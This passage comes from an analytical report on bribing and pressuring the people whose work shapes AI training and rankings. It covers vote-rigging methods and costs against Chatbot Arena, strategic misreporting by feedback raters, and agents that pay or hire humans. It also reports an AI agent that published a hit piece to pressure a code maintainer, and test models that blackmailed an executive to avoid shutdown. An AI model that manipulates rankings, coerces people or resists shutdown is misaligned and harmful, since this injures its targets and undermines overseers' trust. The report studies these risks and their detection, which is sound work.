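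| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The paper estimates that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but GPT-4o needed three times as many to fall one place because it already had more than 77,000. A new model should be much easier to move, since the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* let a model join the leaderboard with as few as 1,000 votes, although most have more. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that even honest rankings can depend on very few people's preferences.

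*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can promote a model even by voting in conversations where it doesn't appear. The leaderboard calculates all scores together, so a vote between two other models can help the target, for instance by lowering the score of the rival just above it. In simulations, 20,000 dishonest votes of this kind raised a model by about ten places, compared with about four if the attacker voted only when the target appeared. Some gains took only hundreds of votes. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker's program sometimes misidentified them, the average gain was three to five places.

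Countermeasures mostly work by making attacks more expensive. The first study estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without countermeasures, nearly all of it for training the program that recognises the target. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare the program for a new prompt each time, at a cost of about $2.20 per conversation. Moving Claude from fifth to first would then cost about $450,000.

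Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results. Their best methods still gained six or seven places instead of nine or ten. This kind of filter also discards honest votes from people who preferred the weaker model's answer.

When the first study appeared in January 2025, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and limits on how often a person could vote, and it was adding login and more bot tests. Chatbot Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. That July, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) reported stronger measures against repetitive conversations and answers that reveal a model's identity.

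Paying real people gets around many of these defences. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* acknowledges that an attacker with enough money could hire many users and avoid detection. If each conversation took a minute and the voters earned $5 an hour (both invented figures), the 206,000 conversations would cost about $17,000 in wages, and a developer might gain far more than that from ranking first.

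Gamblers also have a reason to want Arena's text leaderboard to change. DeFi Rate, a site that covers betting markets, reports that Kalshi and Polymarket will both use the leaderboard on December 31, 2026 to settle bets on the top AI model or company. Gamblers had a similar reason to want Fabian's missile report changed.

A leaderboard can also mislead people when nobody has bought a vote. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to voters. Arena also said it was changing its policies. The Decoder reported on a study's claim that the leaderboard favoured large companies, which Arena disputed.

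Arena lets every developer privately test several unreleased versions of a model. A developer could then release whichever version scored best, and that score would partly reflect luck. Arena therefore treats the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after release. These votes correct for luck, but Arena also gives developers conversations from the private tests. Developers can learn from them what voters like, and the new votes don't correct for that advantage.

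### Raters who misreport to get their way

Raters may also have their own opinions about how a chatbot should behave. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematical analysis of what happens if raters report whatever will get them the model they want. A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences.

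One of their proofs uses an example with two raters, which is easier to follow if the numbers stand for qualities of an answer. Suppose answer A scores 0.5 for brevity and 0.5 for caution, while answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for caution. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about caution. Answer A is worth 0.5 to each rater, or 1 in total, and answer B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second, so a method that maximises the total chooses A.

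Now the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes brevity. Answer A seems to be worth nothing to her (0.5 minus 0.5), so its total falls to 0.5. B's total stays at 0.75, so the method chooses B. By lying, she gains 0.25 and the other rater loses 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a single rater who lies about their preferences can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, however many honest raters there are. Their proof applies to a method that estimates each rater's preferences separately and then adds them up. It doesn't follow that one liar could do as much damage to an ordinary reward model, which pools everyone's comparisons.

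Full protection can greatly reduce the total benefit. With *k* raters, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best possible total, so with ten raters it might deliver only a tenth. This follows from Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options. Following one rater ignores the other nine, and choosing between two fixed options may exclude every good answer.

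Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a compromise that uses the median of the raters' estimated preferences. Under extra assumptions, raters gain little by lying, and the loss in quality shrinks as the number of raters and comparisons grows.

These are worst cases, and real raters may cause far less trouble. The theory also covers only bribes that give a rater an interest in the outcome, such as $500 if the finished chatbot praises a product. A rater paid $5 for each comparison she reverses gains by lying whatever the chatbot ends up saying, so a strategyproof method would not remove her motive. But, as with Dal Bó's decisive-vote bribes, the payer would have to find out how she rated the comparisons.

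### Bribed contractors at Coinbase

None of these studies documents a real rater who took a bribe. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a vendor that caught one would have good reason not to disclose it. There is better evidence about contractors in another kind of outsourced work.

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had offered cash to its overseas customer support agents. The company said the criminals had persuaded "a small group of insiders" to copy customers' data (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). They wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick those customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. The bribed agents worked for outside vendors, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025), and Coinbase expected the breach to cost between $180 million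 and $400 million. Weiss and Roberts (2025) put the number of affected customers in the tens of thousands.

Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025) reports that in the months before May 11, Coinbase had caught agents collecting information they didn't need for their jobs and had fired them. The company realised that these cases were all part of one campaign only when it received an email that day demanding $20 million in Bitcoin.

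The breach shows that some contractors with trusted access will take money from strangers, which is the first step of the capture chain. It doesn't show how many refused. Raters often work under similar arrangements, but a briber would find it hard to tell whether paying one had achieved anything. The briber can check and use a customer list from a support agent straight away, whereas a rater can only slightly influence a model that may not be released for months.

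A bribed rater would also be harder to catch than an agent who opens a customer's record without a reason, because the agent leaves a trace, while marking the worse answer as better looks like a difference of opinion. The vendor might notice if she disagreed with her colleagues unusually often, but not if she did so only on the few questions that mattered to the briber.

### Evaluators who take money from developers

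Organisations that test models get much of their income from the companies whose models they test. Arena, for example, sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks. Sacra's investor research piece *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that this forces Arena to be fair, because any suspicion of favouritism would make the rankings less valuable to paying customers. The argument depends on outsiders being able to notice favouritism, which is easier because Arena has published its ranking software and part of its data.

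A dispute about the mathematics test FrontierMath shows how such funding can stay hidden. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on the test, on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the test, which the research group Epoch AI had created. According to Fortune (2025), an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. The Decoder put the number of mathematicians at more than 60.

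Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the complaint *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing who provided the money until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name its sponsor publicly. Epoch could have told the mathematicians more than it did, because the contract did not stop it from saying that an AI company was paying.

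These accounts don't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or that Epoch changed the test to suit its sponsor. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score. But he added, in a comment quoted by The Decoder, that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the withheld set, which was still unfinished.

The case meets the definition of source capture used here on one narrow point. Epoch took money under a contract that let the sponsor decide when the public could learn who was paying, which kept a relevant fact hidden. Some of the mathematicians might have refused to take part if they had known, and readers might have treated the 25% result with more caution. Epoch has since promised to disclose industry funding and data access from the start.

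The withheld solutions are only a partial safeguard. Epoch can check a model against answers that OpenAI has never received, but OpenAI still gets the 50 problems and could pay its own mathematicians to solve them.

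## AI agents as payers and sources of pressure

Every payer described so far was a person, a company or a government. An AI agent with a budget and an email account could in principle make the same offers and threats. It would need money to spend, a way to find and reach people, a goal that capturing sources would serve, and the persistence to keep going when people don't answer. By late 2026 agents had each of these to some degree, but no agent is known to have paid an author to change what AI systems learn.

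### Wallets and hired hands

AI agents can already make payments without a person approving each one. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models real digital dollars and 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The models paid through x402, a system that lets software pay for a single web request. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error. Other models were easy to cheat. When a seller demanded a second payment for data an agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases.

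The sums were tiny, often a few cents per task, and the company behind the test runs the service through which the models worked. Buying a data file is also much easier than paying an author to change an article, so an agent that pays twice for the same file would probably struggle with the harder task. An agent can compare the file's price with a list and check at once that the file has arrived. There is no list price for softening a paragraph, and an author who takes $20 to do it may keep the money and write what she was going to write anyway.

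A briber also needs people to believe its promises, as Dal Bó's developer did. Ramesh (2026) reports in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* that in June 2026 a cryptocurrency exchange announced a network where agents can hire each other, settle small payments and build lasting reputations without human help. A good reputation there might persuade other agents to trust an agent's promises, but a newspaper editor has no reason to care about it.

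An AI agent can hire people through RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026. The agent can search for workers by skill and location, post a task, and release payment after seeing proof of the work. In December the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no count of finished jobs.

The best count comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), which covers the 303 listings that were public on February 20. Requesters had marked 37 of them as completed, but only two of those had a worker recorded. The 303 listings had room for 12,049 workers in total. Mehta and Deshkumar report that 0.8% of these places were filled, but they also mention 295 filled places, which would be 2.4%. The "more than 11,000 job ads" in Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* were probably also places for workers rather than separate listings.

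A filled place doesn't prove that the worker was paid. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Scattered reports describe finished jobs. Semafor mentions an agent that helped run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. In the first completed booking, according to *AI Agents Are Now Hiring Humans*, an agent hired the site's own founder to preach a religion that agents had invented.

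It is also unclear how many of the employers are agents. Ninety-nine of the listings came through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too. The site labelled the posters of all 99 as human, so a worker could not have told whether a listing came from a person or an agent.

Few of the jobs involved writing. Five listings offered money for social media activity, in one case 500 follows at $1 each, and three of the five came from an account connected to an agent. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, applied for a job that paid $10 to listen to a podcast and tweet about it, but never heard back. If he had got the job and praised the podcast because of the fee, without disclosing the payment, that would have been source capture.

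On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the site's founders say it also handles data collection for AI and robotics companies. An agent that pays people for honest recordings of household chores has not corrupted anyone, but it could use the same account to request staged ones.

### Persuasion and persistence

Once an agent has found someone, it has to persuade them to take the deal. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donors give up money, so this is stronger evidence of persuasion than a changed survey answer. But skill at raising donations may not carry over to persuading a reporter to soften a story for money, because giving to a cause is respectable and the reporter would be risking their reputation.

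AI agents can keep asking without getting tired. One called Adi offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for a startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. He found this off-putting and wrote about it, a reaction that someone offering a bribe would want to avoid.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The clearest case of pressure by an agent involved Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts, where volunteers decide which code changes to accept. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement, and a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, closed the request. Willison (2026) reported on February 12 that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh's supposed prejudice. The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI had submitted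 it, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The Decoder reported that the agent had researched his background before writing the post.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh calls this an attempt to shame him into accepting the change. Coding models learn from public code, so its maintainers are human sources, and an attack meant to change what they accept is pressure in the sense used here. Shambaugh did not give in, so the capture chain stopped at its first step.

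At first nobody knew whether a person had directed the attack. With help from a reader, Shambaugh reconstructed the account's activity and found that it had been active day and night for 59 hours, with the post published about 8 hours in. That is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't show whose idea the post was, since a person could have typed an instruction at any time.

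The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises his account. He called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open software, and said he had neither started the post nor read it before publication. His messages to the agent were mostly short, such as "Respond how you want." He said that when the agent reported negative feedback, he told it to act more professionally. He left it running for six more days and has not explained why.

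He also published the file that set the agent's personality. It was written in ordinary English, with no tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", instructed it not to let humans intimidate it, and allowed it to rewrite the file. If his account is true, he didn't order the attack, but he had told the agent to push back against people like Shambaugh.

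Shambaugh believes the anonymous operator and thinks the agent probably wrote the post on its own, although the operator has an obvious interest in blaming the software. 404 Media is more cautious about such stories in general, because much of the striking behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents, turned out to be people pretending to be AI.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of commenters on the dispute took the agent's side. Ars Technica, a respected source, then accidentally published invented quotations attributed to him in an article about the attack. The reporter had used AI while writing it. Ars Technica withdrew the article and apologised.

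Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He knew how such agents worked, had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and had time to write a long reply the same day. He predicts that the next thousand targets won't be ready. A volunteer with less time, or with something to hide, might accept a small change to make the trouble stop.

### Blackmail in a staged office

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models control of an email account at an invented company. From the emails, a model could learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies did so in around 80%.

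The researchers acknowledged that they built the situation to leave the model few options besides blackmail and failure, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. A model may also realise the scenario is invented, since an affair and a shutdown planned for the same afternoon sound like fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. This gap makes it hard to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting, although what a model writes about its beliefs may be poor evidence of them.

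Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI to the 1970s studies that credited apes with language, and argued that AI researchers relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked proper control conditions and described models as if they had human motives. The blackmail tests show that models of that time could find a secret and see how to use it, but not how often a deployed agent would threaten a real author. The tested models have also since been replaced.

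### Real people posting what AI writes

An AI system can also coordinate people without threatening them or posing as a person. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls one form of this "cyborg propaganda". A campaign's organisers use an app to send participants an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. A language model turns it into thousands of messages, each adapted to a participant's background and writing style, and the participants post them from their own accounts. The system then monitors the reactions and adjusts the next instruction. On "autopilot", it can also choose divisive topics and draft the instructions, with little human involvement.

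The paper is conceptual, but parts of the system exist. Kunst and colleagues cite reporting on LogiVote, which writes a unique comment for each user to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. For other products, they use the sellers' promotional material as evidence of what the sellers promise.

Supporters have been captured if the app pays them to post such messages and they hide the payment, much like influencers on a secret commission. They have not been captured if they post the messages because they agree with them, even if their friends would be surprised to learn who wrote the words. In the known cases, the payer is a campaign run by people, and the AI only makes it easier to give each participant something different to say.

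Kunst and colleagues also warn that a long campaign could bias later models that train on the posts. They base this forecast on experiments in which researchers put false text directly into training data, whereas real posts would first have to get past crawlers and filters. In addition, the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in their larger models mostly faded after instruction tuning.

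### Whose aim the agent serves

An agent can bribe or pressure people in pursuit of an ordinary goal set by whoever deployed it. For example, a company might tell its agent to get more favorable coverage of a solvent, and the agent might decide that paying bloggers is the quickest way, even if nobody at the company thought of bribery. MJ Rathbun is a similar case if its operator is telling the truth, because he wanted it to contribute code and it chose the attack as a means to that end.

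An agent might instead pursue its own aim. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list four kinds of attacker who might poison a model: states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents. Their example of a misaligned agent is one that tampers with its successor's training so that the successor shares its goals. They thought models at the time probably lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to do this, but might soon acquire them. Models have become considerably more capable since then.

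Such an agent might have little use for bribery. Banerjee and Aarne point out that AI companies already use models to write code and increasingly want them to do research. An agent that can edit training data itself doesn't need to pay a blogger. Paying outsiders makes more sense for an agent without that access, or one that wants to influence another company's model.

### What cheaper approaches would change

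Agents could make it much cheaper to approach people. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a research question cost an average of $2.20 in computing with Claude Fable 5.2 and 1.5 cents with GPT-6 Luna. If an agent could find an author, read her work and write to her for $2, a human fixer charged $200 to do the same, and one author in ten accepted, each acceptance would cost an average of $20 with the agent and $2,000 with the fixer, excluding any payment to the author. This comparison between agent and fixer is a forecast based on invented figures.

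| | Hobbyist who wants $20 | Editor who wants $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per acceptance with a human fixer | $2,020 | $22,000 |
| Cost per acceptance with an agent | $40 | $20,020 |

The agent cuts the cost of paying a hobbyist by 98% but that of paying an editor by only 9%. In Besley and Prat's formula, the transaction cost τ falls from 101 to 2 for the hobbyist and barely changes for the editor. Agents would therefore matter most for small offers to many minor authors, whom a human fixer would not bother to approach.

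Many small offers are hard to keep secret. If one in ten hobbyists accepted, paying a hundred would mean approaching a thousand, and if one in 200 of those approached made the offer public, there would be about five disclosures. A mass campaign would therefore have to keep working after the offers became public, which would depend on nobody finding out who was behind it.

Agents may help a payer more by making it harder to hold anyone responsible than by being cheap. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun stayed anonymous even after he came forward, and he had switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did. An agent on RentAHuman usually works for a company or a developer who connected it to the site, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and a court could look for that company or developer. But if nobody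 told the agent to bribe anyone, a prosecutor would have trouble proving that anyone intended a bribe.

### Reasons for doubt

Every payment in Chen and colleagues' study was recorded on a public blockchain, so they could grade their agents by matching each payment to the seller's quote. An investigator who learned of one bribed author could likewise look for other payments from the same wallet. A wallet doesn't carry its owner's name, but exchanges that turn digital dollars into cash often check identities. A careful payer can use many wallets, but doing so adds back some of the cost that the agent saved.

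Identity checks now apply mainly to workers, although checking employers matters more. RentAHuman offers to verify workers' profiles, but workers could learn almost nothing from its labels about who was hiring. Requiring employers to prove who they are would remove much of the anonymity, at least on that site.

People also make these encounters public. Shambaugh published his account, and Rogers turned his messages from Adi into an article. A blogger may have less reason to keep quiet about an offer from a machine than about one from a friend, since posting a screenshot betrays nobody. Workers who have done small jobs without being paid, as Mehta and Deshkumar's test suggests some have, may also stop believing such offers.

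Some offers would be easy to screen out. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules on the 303 listings, and together these flagged 51 abusive listings and one harmless one. The rule that caught the most flagged jobs with many places at low pay. A mass offer to hobbyists would fit that description if an agent posted it as a single listing, but the rule would not catch the same offer sent as a thousand separate emails.

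## How well paid or pressured content can be detected

A payer who completes the first four steps of the capture chain can still fail at the fifth if somebody notices the changed content and corrects it. Investigators can look for the payment itself by following the money. Most other methods rely on side effects of large-scale payment, such as one person running many accounts or several authors using the same wording. These methods would probably miss an author who gives in to a threat, because she usually has one account and writes alone.

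### Paid editors on Wikipedia

Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia*, trained software to detect secretly paid-for articles and the editors behind them. Bayer (2020), in *Automatic detection of covert paid editing; Wiki Workshop 2020*, describes their data, which included 1,006 accounts that Wikipedia's own investigations had linked to paid editing and 98 more identified by hand. For comparison, the team used new articles by little-used accounts that had passed a manual check.

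A high share of tiny edits was one of the best clues that an editor was paid. Paid editors typically made about ten trivial changes to gain the right to create articles, then posted a promotional one. The software scored the paid article higher than the honest one in 98.3% of random pairs, and the paid editor higher than the honest one in 94%.

SmartSE, the Wikipedia editor who had put together the dataset, cautioned in a comment under Bayer's article that the software had classed 50% of new articles as paid when it was last tried on them, although the researchers might have improved it since. Other editors expected professional firms to change their habits once they knew which clues the software used. One editor replied that cruder operators produce most of the paid material, so software that caught only them would still free people to pursue the rest.

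### Why most flags can be wrong

Software that does well in a test can still be wrong about most of the edits it flags in use, because paid edits are rare. If 1% of a million edits are paid, a detector that catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 9,000 paid edits and 49,500 unpaid ones.

| | Paid edits | Honest edits |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 |

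Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags are correct, or about 15%. If the site automatically removed every flagged edit, it would delete more than five honest edits for each paid one and leave 1,000 paid edits up. The detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of honest edits if even half its flags were to be correct.

The detector is still useful for choosing which edits people should check. One in six or seven flagged edits would be paid, compared with one in a hundred edits picked at random.

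An AI developer filtering a training corpus might accept wrongly flagging more pages, since many pages cover most subjects. But if only four honest pages discuss a solvent, one wrong flag removes a quarter of them. A payer who knew how the detector worked could also try to get honest pages flagged.

The same detector would look far better in a test where a third of the edits were paid, because 90% of its flags would be right. Researchers often test on samples like this because they need enough paid examples. In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) used a sample in which 34% of the edits came from *sockpuppets*, accounts through which one person poses as several. They collected 23,610 past investigations. In each test case, their software learned from the edit summaries of one guilty account and then looked for the same person's other accounts.

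The software caught 71% of the sockpuppets' edits, and 69% of its flags were right. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 16% of honest edits. If only 1% of edits came from sockpuppets, about 4% of its flags would be right. Raszewski and De Kock meant it for accounts that someone has already accused, where guilt is much more common, and they say it cannot replace human investigators. They also warn that it could expose people who have good reasons for a second account, such as editors who would be in danger if others knew what they wrote. A tool for finding paid editors could therefore help someone identify honest editors and threaten them.

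### Products that share reviewers

The Wikipedia studies used data on editors who had already been caught. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) instead used data from the market for fake reviews. Research assistants visited Facebook groups where Amazon sellers asked for five-star reviews and later refunded the price of the product. The groups averaged about 16,000 members. The researchers identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews and compared them with 2,714 competing products.

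| What the software examined | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers shared with other products | 80% | 16% |
| Text of the reviews | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 34% | 21% |
| Everything, including ratings and timing | 83% | 12% |

Some of the "wrongly flagged" products may have bought reviews somewhere else.

Sellers who buy reviews can be detected by the reviewers they share, because they rely on the same small group, while an honest product draws its reviews from millions of customers. A seller can ask for different wording, but would struggle to find willing reviewers who have never worked for anyone else. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) also states that links through shared reviewers are hard to forge. It adds that these links change daily as sellers launch and withdraw products, and that a fake group can dominate a new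 product's first reviews.

He and colleagues advise against simply banning suspected sellers, because some would be innocent and a seller might buy fake reviews for a competitor to get it banned. They suggest showing suspected products lower in search results, which removes the profit from cheating and does less harm if the suspicion is wrong.

Paid content can be more closely linked than honest content on one site and less closely linked on another. On Wikipedia, Joshi and colleagues found that paid articles were less closely linked through shared editors than honest ones, because paid editors worked only on the few pages they wanted to promote. A vendor who placed articles for fifty clients through the same ten bloggers would leave a pattern like Amazon's, but a solvent maker who paid one toxicologist would leave no pattern.

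### Shared wording

Text matching works best when investigators know what to look for. Waight and colleagues could find Chinese state text in a training corpus because they had the government's scripts. Without a script, investigators can look for accounts that post the same thing. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) examined every campaign in Twitter's published database of *astroturfing*, in which a political organiser gets people to pose as ordinary citizens. On average, 74% of the accounts in a campaign had posted or reposted the same content as others in it. The average across all campaigns may be lower, because Twitter could list only the ones it had caught.

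Language models now make such copying unnecessary. *TeleTwin* (2026) points out that most tests for coordination rely on identical links, hashtags or text, or on close timing. A language model can give every account its own paraphrase or translation at no extra cost. Software that compares meaning might still connect the messages, but *TeleTwin* leaves open how well this works. Detectors of AI-written text are unreliable on short posts in several languages, and they do not help when a paid author writes every word herself.

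*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that not every coordinated pattern comes from manipulation. Newspapers that print the same agency report would publish almost identical wording.

### Tracing an answer back to its documents

An auditor could also start from a suspicious answer and look for the documents behind it. If the chatbot searched the web, the auditor can begin with the sources it cited. If it answered from training alone, the auditor needs access to the training data.

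*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for models whose training data is public. It searches all 3.2 billion training documents for word-for-word matches with an answer in about 4.5 seconds. It would find a sponsored phrase that the model repeated exactly, but not a claim that the model had reworded. The researchers also caution that a match does not show that the document caused the answer.

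*Influence functions* estimate how a model's answer would have changed if the developer had left a given document out of training, without retraining the model. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied a version of this method to an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens of text, about a thirtieth as much text as *OLMoTrace* searches.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods find the right text. They trained small models with and without the sentences supporting particular facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For facts learned only when those sentences were included, they examined the ten sentences each method ranked as most influential. At best, 35% of these mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For models trained on Wikipedia, the best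 figure was 26%, and most of the other sentences mentioned only one half. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unwarranted blame.

An error in a model may not always come from a single document. In one study, a model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the facts that its training text supported. A model trained without the sentences supporting those facts lacked only 261 of them, so it must have picked up or guessed the rest from other text.

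Spreading a claim over many documents makes it harder to trace. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a model on invented facts and tried to find the documents it had learned each fact from. A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had only one, but found fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50, all worded differently.

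The older methods missed documents mainly because they averaged their scores over a whole document, although only a few words stated the fact. The usual formula also gave little weight to words that the model already predicted with confidence, and these could be the words that stated the fact. Correcting both problems raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. A payer who commissions fifty differently worded articles would therefore be hard to detect with the older methods but easier to detect with the corrected ones.

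Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and variants of them. To make their test harder, they disguised most of the questions and added decoys that resembled the true sources but lacked the answers. Their best method put a true source among its top ten 52% of the time, compared with 37% for the best ordinary text search. A real corpus has billions of documents, so an auditor would probably do worse.

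Simple keyword search can beat these methods, but mainly when the answer shares rare words with its source. *DATE-LM* (2025) found that methods based on the model's training did better once the researchers had removed that overlap. *DebugLM* (2026) tested keyword search on one set of short answers and found that it traced none of them. The *DebugLM* method adds source labels during training so that the model can indicate which dataset an answer came from. Only the developer can add these labels, and has to do so before anyone suspects a problem.

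Even a perfect method of tracing a chatbot's claim back to its training data would identify only the document the claim came from. It could show that the chatbot learned from a toxicologist's review of a solvent, but not that the solvent's maker had paid for the review.

### Finding the money

Evidence of payment usually comes from paperwork or from people who took part. Clock Tower X had to file its contracts only because it was working for a foreign government. An American solvent maker that paid an American blogger would not have to file its contract.

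Investigators can also pose as customers. The Signpost's *2019 Picture of the Year, 200 French paid editing accounts blocked* (2020) reports that volunteers on the French Wikipedia did this to catch firms that sold undisclosed editing. They blocked more than 200 accounts, 80 of which they believed belonged to several public relations firms. This works only with firms that accept new customers, and a careful firm might check who is asking.

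A firm that gets caught can learn to hide better, as Portland did. A former PR firm employee told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught."

### A paid expert and a missing page

Paid content is hardest to detect when a real expert writes it in her own voice. She has one account with a long and honest history. Her wording is original, and she may believe most of what she writes. An auditor who traced a chatbot's answer to her article would find a respected author and might trust the answer more.

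Comparing a paid expert with similar unpaid experts helps a little. Suppose that 30% of toxicologists with no industry money consider a solvent low-risk. One paid toxicologist who agrees with them proves nothing. But if 12 of the 15 with grants from the manufacturer agree, honest differences of opinion are a poor explanation, because if 15 unpaid toxicologists were picked at random, at least 12 would agree only about once in 11,000 times.

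The manufacturer may still have chosen people who already agreed with it. Comparing what each expert wrote before and after the grant would help to rule that out. This evidence shows influence on a group but cannot prove that any one member was influenced. Gathering it also requires knowing who received grants, which a secret payer hides.

Omission is harder still to detect, because there is no text to examine, except where a site such as Wikipedia records deletions. If an editor never writes the story, investigators can only ask what she would normally have covered. Suppose unpaid trade journals report 60% of safety recalls. Missing one recall would not be unusual, but the odds of a journal missing eight in a row by the same manufacturer by chance are about 1 in 1,500. Someone who checked 3,000 journals would still expect to find about two like this even if nobody had paid any of them.

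This comparison fails if the payer has silenced everyone. Investigators then need a record that does not depend on the silenced sources, such as a regulator's list of recalls or a court file. If the only people who know about a defect are those who took the money, there may be no such record.

Comparing pages is slow, and AI agents have not done it reliably. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on flagged edits to obscure Wikipedia articles. Some of the edits softened criticism on behalf of someone connected to the subject, and others were honest. To judge them properly, an agent had to read three or four articles. The agents rarely went beyond the first page, and their decisions scored between 41% and 62%, with partial credit for reasonable alternatives. Hints about what to check did not consistently improve their scores.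 Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among those tested, so agents may be better at this now.

### How long known operations lasted

Known operations lasted anywhere from a few months to 17 years before the public learned of them.

| Operation | Time before exposure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Monsanto's hidden part in the glyphosate review | 17 years | Emails released in lawsuits |
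| Wikipedia edits for Portland's clients | Nine to ten years from the first alleged edit | Former employees |
| Bribes to Peruvian television | At least two years | A leaked videotape |
| Bribes to Coinbase's support agents | Months | The criminals' own ransom demand |
| Israel's funding of the Hanover Institute | Less than four months | Required filings and reporters |

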